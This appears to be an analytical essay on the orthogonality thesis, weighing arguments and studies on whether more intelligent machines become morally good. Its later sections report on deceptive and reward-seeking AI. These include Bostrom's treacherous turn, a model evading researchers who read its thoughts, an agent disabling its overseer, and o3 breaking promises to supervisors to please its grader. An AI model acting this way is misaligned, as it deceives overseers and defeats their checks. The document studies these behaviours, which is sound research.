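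Häggström notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and that making an agent more intelligent should mean improving it in at least one of them without making it worse in any other. On this definition, a brilliant mathematician with poor moral judgement is neither more nor less intelligent than a wise person who can't add. If moral understanding is one of the dimensions, an agent can never lose any of it by becoming more intelligent. But this follows from the definition alone, and engineers could still build a machine that gained in planning and lost in moral understanding.

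Barta argues that a "godlike" superintelligence, one as capable, knowledgeable and good as physically possible, cannot exist. The argument relies on a *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another, and assumes that at least some gains in capability or intelligence at the frontier reduce goodness.

This premise has little support. Barta says that trade-offs are normal in engineering and describes how one might arise here. Learning the last fact about physics might require an experiment that destroys the experimenter, or a very knowledgeable being might discover that there are no moral truths and stop being kind. Barta thinks these scenarios deserve some credence because nobody can strictly disprove them, but that is far from enough to establish the premise. The scenario about morality also assumes that the being's kindness depended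 on its moral beliefs.

A second problem is that Barta makes goodness part of the definition of "godlike", so the conclusion is only that nothing fits the definition. A very capable machine, good or bad, could still exist. The size of the trade-off also matters. Suppose engineers can choose between three designs, scoring 100 for capability and 95 for goodness, 99 for each, or 95 for capability and 100 for goodness. No design scores 100 for both, but most people would be delighted with the second. If Barta's premise is true, it refutes the claim that the most capable possible mind would also be the best possible one, but not the more modest claim that every very capable mind would be decent.

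### What people expect of clever machines

Most people seem to find it natural that an intelligent machine would be morally good. Myers and Everett (2026) tested this in nine preregistered studies in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*. They report 3,895 participants, though the listed samples add up to 3,913. Participants in the five main studies were from the UK and took part online.

In those studies, people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in intelligence, and then rated how moral he or it was. Others rated this before and after reading that a breakthrough had greatly increased his or its intelligence. People expected the more intelligent agents to be more moral. In the first breakthrough study that included Tom, the breakthrough raised morality ratings by about 0.2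 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

These participants might have had the thick sense of "intelligent" in mind. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told people to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had. They also separated *moral competence*, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. After a breakthrough in intelligence, ratings of competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI, while ratings of motivation rose by about 0.8 for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

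It makes sense to expect a more capable machine to understand moral norms better. The rise in expected motivation is more surprising, because the instructions had defined intelligence in the thin sense. In the final study, Myers and Everett asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and people again expected both competence and motivation to increase. They also expected the agents to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though the results for danger were mixed across the studies.

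Myers and Everett doubt that people simply assume one good quality brings all the others, since some effects were much larger than others. Participants may also have assumed that a company able to build such a machine would make it behave well, although the stories mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. People don't always link greater intelligence with morality. In earlier research that Myers and Everett cite, people associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality.

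These findings don't settle whether intelligence makes minds moral, and Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. They also cite evidence that more capable AI systems now tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, which they attribute mainly to deliberate safety training. But the studies give philosophers a reason to be careful with their own intuitions. If people readily infer good motives from skill alone, then the apparent obviousness of a premise linking the two is weak evidence for it.

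### The comparison with valid reasoning

A defender of convergence can reply that everyone's idea of rationality is partly normative. When we call someone's reasoning valid, we mean that it meets a standard, and people who reason invalidly make a mistake whether or not they accept the standard. We don't object that logicians are imposing their own values. Even the thin sense of "rational" includes a standard, because decision theory, as Müller and Cannon point out, describes how people should choose, not how they do. If there are standards for beliefs and for means, critics need a reason to say there are none for ends. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. The man can plan perfectly well, yet most of us think something has gone wrong with him.

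This is a good reply to anyone who objects to evaluative words as such. But logic differs from morality in ways that matter for prediction. Suppose a machine reasons, "If there is a fire, the alarm rings; the alarm is ringing; so there is a fire." It will call the fire brigade whenever burnt toast sets off the alarm. A machine that often reasoned like this could not outdo humans at much, so we can expect a superintelligence to reason validly most of the time. Wanting only paperclips doesn't cause false predictions or bad plans in the same way. The rules of logic also apply to all reasoners alike, whereas Murphy argued that an agent's reasons to care for others may depend on what kind of agent it is.

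The defender can add that invalid reasoning is a mistake even if it never harms the reasoner, and that having a worthless goal may be a mistake in the same sense. That may be true, but a machine could keep such a goal forever without getting any worse at producing paperclips.

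## What does this mean for the orthogonality thesis?

The standard example in favour of orthogonality is a machine that pursues a worthless goal brilliantly and never tires of it. The example refutes the claim that every superintelligence must be good, but only if such a machine is possible. Anyone who asks Plantinga to show that a perfect being is possible should also ask people who use this example to show that the machine is possible.

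### Imagining a paperclip-maker

Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count sand, calculate pi or make paperclips. He also gives a reason, which is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. But many people find the example convincing by itself, and their reasoning seems to be this:

1. Someone can conceive of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, without noticing a contradiction.
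2. Whatever someone can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. So such a superintelligence is possible.
4. So it is false that every possible superintelligence has worthwhile goals.

The third line is a possibility premise, and it plays the same role here as Plantinga's does in the modal argument. (The comparison is this report's own.) The second line is the weak one, because we can imagine things that are impossible. I can imagine a mathematician squaring the circle with ruler and compass, but only because I leave out the actual construction, where the contradiction would show up. Imagining a brilliant machine and a mountain of paperclips leaves out nearly everything about how the machine thinks, so I could miss a contradiction there too.

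Imagination is also a poor guide to unfamiliar minds. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably gave the monsters human desires without considering whether such creatures would have them. Bostrom uses the example to warn, fairly, against expecting human motives in machines. But if we are this bad at imagining other minds, we should also be cautious when a machine with very strange motives seems easy to imagine.

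Believers in convergence can start from something equally easy to conceive. Let M be "some superintelligence has a worthless final goal".

| For orthogonality | For convergence |
|---|---|
| It is conceivable that M is true. | It is conceivable that M is impossible. |
| So M is possible: ◇M. | So M is possibly impossible: ◇□¬M. |
| | So, by the S5 rule, M is impossible: □¬M. |

As with the reverse modal argument about God, someone who accepts both opening lines as evidence of possibility has made a mistake somewhere. Suppose it is a necessary truth that no mind could fully understand what is good and remain indifferent to it. Then a machine that understands everything and wants only paperclips is impossible, but it would be just as easy to imagine. So the ease of imagining it can't show that the supposition is false.

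### Where the two sides differ

Defenders of orthogonality have less to establish, because they need only one possible exception to convergence, while their opponents must show that every possible design converges. The defenders could still be wrong, because there may be no exception. Similarly, a single number would refute the claim that there is no largest prime, but no such number exists.

They also have an advantage in what could count as evidence. Whatever is actual is possible, so if somebody built a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips, that would prove the most disputed premise in the case for the weak thesis, which is that such a machine is possible. A thousand kind superintelligences wouldn't refute this premise, because the next design might be different. Observation could therefore establish that a bad superintelligence is possible but could never establish that one is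 impossible. (It is not an experiment that anyone should run.)

We can also test whether a paperclip-maker is possible by describing in more detail how it forms its plans, stores its goal and learns from mistakes. Each detail could expose a hidden contradiction, and if none does, we should become slightly more confident that such an agent is possible. The claim that all possible superintelligences are good is hard to test in a similar way, short of proving it.

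### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI built to make paperclips could learn every moral truth and still have no reason to change its goal. Many philosophers think he was wrong, so the orthogonality thesis would be easier to dispute if it depended on his view.

Bostrom argues that it doesn't. Besides his point about desires of overriding strength, he suggests that a machine might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. He also suggests that engineers might build a powerful planner so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

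The suggestion about missing beliefs works better for Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence" than for a superintelligence. A mind that greatly outdoes us in virtually every domain would presumably learn most of what we can learn, and moral knowledge would be a large gap. The alien planner is a better example, because internalism is about moral judgements and doesn't apply to a system that makes none. But Bostrom only says that the thesis could hold *if* such a system is possible. He shows that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, but not that it is true.

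### Building one instead

Armstrong tries to construct a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal rather than just imagine one. He starts with AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that receives a reward signal and collects it about as well as any agent could. The definition works for any signal, so if the signal is connected to a measure of some goal, such as the number of paperclips, the result is an agent that is extremely good at making paperclips.

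This definition is much better than a mental picture because it specifies every part. But AIXI needs unlimited computation, so no physical machine could run it, and even the computable versions need enormous resources. AIXI also maximizes its reward signal, not the number of paperclips. A clever enough agent might therefore seize control of the signal and ignore paperclips, though controlling the signal would hardly be a more moral goal.

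Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's resources that wants paperclips and sets out to design the best paperclip-maker our universe allows. He expects it to succeed. But if no efficient paperclip-maker could exist, even a designer with unlimited resources would fail, so the thought experiment adds no independent evidence. He also lists what anyone who denies orthogonality must accept, including that a whole society with huge resources couldn't build such a machine in a million years. He admits that these consequences follow from the denial and only illustrate how strong it is. An opponent can accept them all, just as someone who knows that the circle can't be squared accepts that a million years wouldn't help.

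His argument from Oracles is more persuasive. An *Oracle* is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone carried out a certain plan. Connect one to a much simpler program that does three things:

1. It lists possible plans.
2. It asks the Oracle how many paperclips each plan would produce.
3. It carries out the plan with the highest number.

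The combined system has the Oracle's foresight and wants only paperclips. Anyone who thinks such a system is impossible has to say that Oracles are impossible. A believer in convergence could consistently say this, on the grounds that anything clever enough to be an Oracle would care about people, realise what the program was for, and refuse to answer or lie. But this would have to be true of every possible system with such predictive ability. That is hard to believe, because working out how many paperclips a factory would produce doesn't seem to require any view about whether to build it.

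Armstrong has simpler methods for machines at the human level. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, without becoming less intelligent. Similarly, engineers could build a machine in which a simple part measures progress towards some goal and threatens to erase a cleverer part that wants to survive. The cleverer part would still want survival for its own sake, but the machine as a whole would behave as though it wanted the goal. If the cleverer part were very intelligent, though, it might find a way to disable the simple part.

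Armstrong also asks why machines that lose the goals people give them should all end up with the same goals. Accidents and bad engineering would more naturally produce a wide variety. Anyone who predicts convergence needs to explain what would lead every machine to the same goals, even when its designers know about this tendency and are trying to prevent it.

### Hidden motives, human and divine

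Much of this debate depends on how seriously to take a bare possibility. Danaher thinks people who predict disaster from AI often take such possibilities too seriously, or at least haven't said how seriously they should take them.

Orthogonality is one premise of Bostrom's prediction of disaster. An obvious objection to the prediction is that engineers could test a machine in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly machine might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the *treacherous turn*. Good behaviour in the test would then be poor evidence of good goals.

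Danaher compares this reply to sceptical theism. When a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire, its suffering seems pointless, but the sceptical theist says God may have reasons humans cannot grasp. On both views, a superior mind may have purposes hidden from us, so we cannot infer how things are from how they seem.

Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Suppose a believer finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If God may have a hidden reason for permitting this, the believer can't be confident that a rescue would be for the best. Danaher draws a similar consequence for AI. If a machine might conceal its abilities, for all we know some existing machine is already doing so. In 2015, he suggested Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson as candidates.

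Danaher thinks this can lead in two directions. We might find the consequence absurd and go back to trusting careful tests. Or we might accept it, in which case we should stop AI research altogether, which is more than Bostrom recommends. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks both sides to agree on a standard for claims about what a superintelligence could do.

The standard an exception must meet depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. One possible exception, however outlandish, is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence must be good. To show that engineers could build a bad one, the exception has to be physically and technically possible. To show that we should be frightened, it also has to be reasonably likely. Danaher's complaint is therefore no objection to the weak orthogonality thesis, but it does apply when someone establishes the first conclusion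 and then talks as though they had established the last.

We can also investigate a machine's hidden motives in ways that we can't investigate God's. Researchers can copy a machine, change what it believes and see whether it acts differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained the new beliefs into the models instead of stating them in the instructions, partly because a capable model might recognise a stated belief as a test. They reproduce hand-picked transcripts of models recognising such tests, including one in which the model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward it.

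Some evidence supports the worry that a machine might behave well because it is being watched, and researchers have begun to find ways around the problem. That makes the worry different from an appeal to God's unknowable reasons. But Bostrom also imagines a machine that knows researchers are reading its thoughts and adjusts them accordingly. No test result would count against that version of the worry, and Danaher is right to ask how much weight it deserves.

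### From one destination to many

Häggström suggests thinking of a machine's final goal as a point that may move as the machine reflects. A *convergence point* is a goal where this movement can end. If orthogonality is true, nearly every goal is a convergence point. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, the only convergence point is the goal that objective morality prescribes, or perhaps there are a few if morality leaves some goals tied. There might also be an intermediate number, or none if goals keep changing forever.

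To see how these cases differ, suppose a machine gives weight x to people's welfare and the rest to paperclips, so it cares only about paperclips when x is 0 and only about welfare when x is 1. Each round of reflection replaces x with a new value.

| What each round does to x | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 | Convergence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.4, 0.4, ... | 0.6, 0.6, ... | Every value |
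| Moves it halfway to 1 | 0.7, 0.85, ... towards 1 | 0.8, 0.9, ... towards 1 | 1 |
| Replaces it with 3x² − 2x³ | 0.35, 0.28, ... towards 0 | 0.65, 0.72, ... towards 1 | 0 and 1, and ½ for a machine that starts exactly there |

In the last row, designers don't have to give the machine exactly the right goal, because reflection will correct any goal that starts above ½. If the goal starts slightly below ½, reflection makes it worse. Häggström concludes that in such a case safety researchers' main task would be to find out which convergence points are desirable and which starting points lead to them.

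Even the middle row might not refute the weak orthogonality thesis. A machine that starts at 0 is only at 0.5 after one round, and it might become superintelligent before it had reflected much. It could then take over the world before its goals had converged. To rule this out, a defender of convergence would have to show that a mind can't become that capable without completing most of the reflection.

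*Obliqueness* is another intermediate view. On the graph that gave orthogonality its name, goals and intelligence are perpendicular. On this view they are at a slant, so becoming more intelligent tends to change what a mind wants but doesn't settle all of it. There are several arguments for this:

- Intelligence makes preferences more consistent. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. A cleverer agent would notice and change its preferences.
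- Intelligence changes the picture of the world in which an agent's goals make sense. Someone might want to stay the same person by keeping the same atoms, and then learn that swapping two identical atoms makes no difference to anything. They would have to want something slightly different.
- Beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose that Ann thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and that for her an umbrella is worth 4 if it rains and −3 if it doesn't. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance, and his values are 2.5 and −7.5. Both calculate that taking the umbrella is worth 0.5 on average, and if they respond in the same way to new evidence about the weather, they will always make the same choice. If their behaviour doesn't show where beliefs end and values begin, it is hard to be sure that intelligence improves the beliefs and leaves the values alone.

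These are reasonable doubts about the strong orthogonality thesis, because they suggest that some goals would be awkward for a very intelligent agent to hold. They are much weaker objections to the weak thesis. An agent can consistently rank every possible future by the number of paperclips in it. If it learned better physics, it might have to decide exactly what counts as a paperclip, but it could still want as many of them as possible. These arguments also don't suggest that revising its goals in this way would make an agent kinder.

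### Likely without being necessary

Machines can be predictable even if the orthogonality thesis is true. Bostrom points out that we can expect a machine to pursue the goal that competent designers give it, and that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. If every company trained its machines on much the same texts and by much the same methods, the machines might well end up with similar values. That similarity would result from their shared training and would tell us little about intelligence itself.

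A proof that a wicked superintelligence is possible would not show that anyone is likely to build one. When we decide what to build, that likelihood matters more than the proof. Häggström recommends treating the Tall Order as uncertain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is true and would keep us safe, and that the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 10%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10% = 8%, which is still very serious.

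We can reasonably give a probability to something that is either necessary or impossible, as when we call the forty-digit number "probably composite" before anyone has checked. Häggström notes that standard decision theory may not suit such cases, but his conclusion needs only the rough idea.

### Learning values along with words

Evidence from today's systems bears on what is likely, but it neither proves nor disproves the weak thesis. A pattern among a few trained models doesn't show that every possible mind shares it, and none of the models in the following studies is a superintelligence, so none can be an example of a bad one. Whether the evidence matters to the strong thesis depends on whether it shows that skill at achieving goals comes more easily with some goals than with others.

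Dung argues that a critic of orthogonality has to show this. He thinks current AI research suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. Engineers can choose almost any reward, as long as it isn't too rare, and the system can become excellent at collecting it, even if that means going in circles in a video game. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence.

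*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models are different because they absorb values together with knowledge. They learn by predicting human text, and people mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "morally wrong". The essay also says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material. That is too confident, because people also write about murder and fraud, and later training can change how a model uses what it has learned.

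The essay also makes a more general argument. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways, too many for anyone to examine. A mind has to ignore nearly everything, and the essay holds that it uses a rich set of values to decide what to ignore. If so, a mind with a single narrow goal couldn't cope with the real world. The argument is meant to apply to any intelligence, so it would threaten even the weak thesis if it were right.

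But chess programs beat every human player without examining every sequence of moves, and with no goal except, at most, winning. They have learned which moves are worth considering. A paperclip-maker would also need to judge what is relevant, but judging relevance to paperclips might be enough. A defender of the essay can reply that chess is a tiny domain. Whether one goal could guide learning in a much larger domain is close to the question Dung leaves open.

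### Pleasing the grader

The text a model learns from doesn't determine how it behaves after further training. Højmark and colleagues studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what people intended or to get high scores from its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers. The two are hard to tell apart because a model with either aim behaves the same whenever the grader rewards what people intended.

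They therefore made two copies of the model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With about 300 trials in each condition, they broke it this often:

| Stage of training | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
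|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its behaviour changed relatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties. This makes it less likely that the later model was just more responsive to whatever it had read.

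This is a kind of convergence, but not towards good values. The models' final goals may not even have converged, because the test doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. The result is mildly encouraging for the strong thesis, because the later model used much the same skills to keep its promise or to break it, depending on what it believed about the grader. Those skills therefore seem usable for more than one aim.

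The trend may also depend on the details of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment during a course, using published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One attempt on a different model can't overturn the original finding, and the method may have worked less well on Olmo 3. But the result is a reason not to assume that every capable system must develop reward-seeking.

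### How traits spread

Training can also make models alike in ways that nobody intended. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how a trait can spread even though the reward doesn't target it. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 100 times, and 40 of the answers begin by complimenting the user. Of those 40, 30 are correct, and so are 30 of the other 60. If training rewards only correctness and makes future answers resemble the 60 correct ones, the share with compliments rises from 40% to 30/60 = 50%.

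Soubki and colleagues derive their account from a general description of how traits change in training, and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)

where z measures the trait, w is how strongly training favours each answer compared with the average, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two go together. In the example, it gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. They tested their version on language models and found that its estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

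Whether training makes a trait more or less common depends on whether the trait happens to accompany success. If only 20 of the 40 complimentary answers had been correct, and 40 of the others, the share with compliments would have fallen to 20/60, or about 33%. Two companies that set different problems might therefore push the same trait in opposite directions. So trained systems could converge or diverge on a trait without any link between it and intelligence itself. This has little bearing on the strong thesis, which concerns how hard it is for a mind to combine a goal with intelligence, not how often a particular kind of training produces the goal.

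Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, with the aim of finding the causes of bad traits and removing them. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when those pressures favour reward-seeking. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every game, while a trick specific to one game is useless in the next. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

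If that is right, companies that train their systems on an ever wider range of tasks may all end up with systems that try to please their graders. The companies could then reasonably expect convergence without proof that it had to happen, and they could try to prevent it by changing the training.
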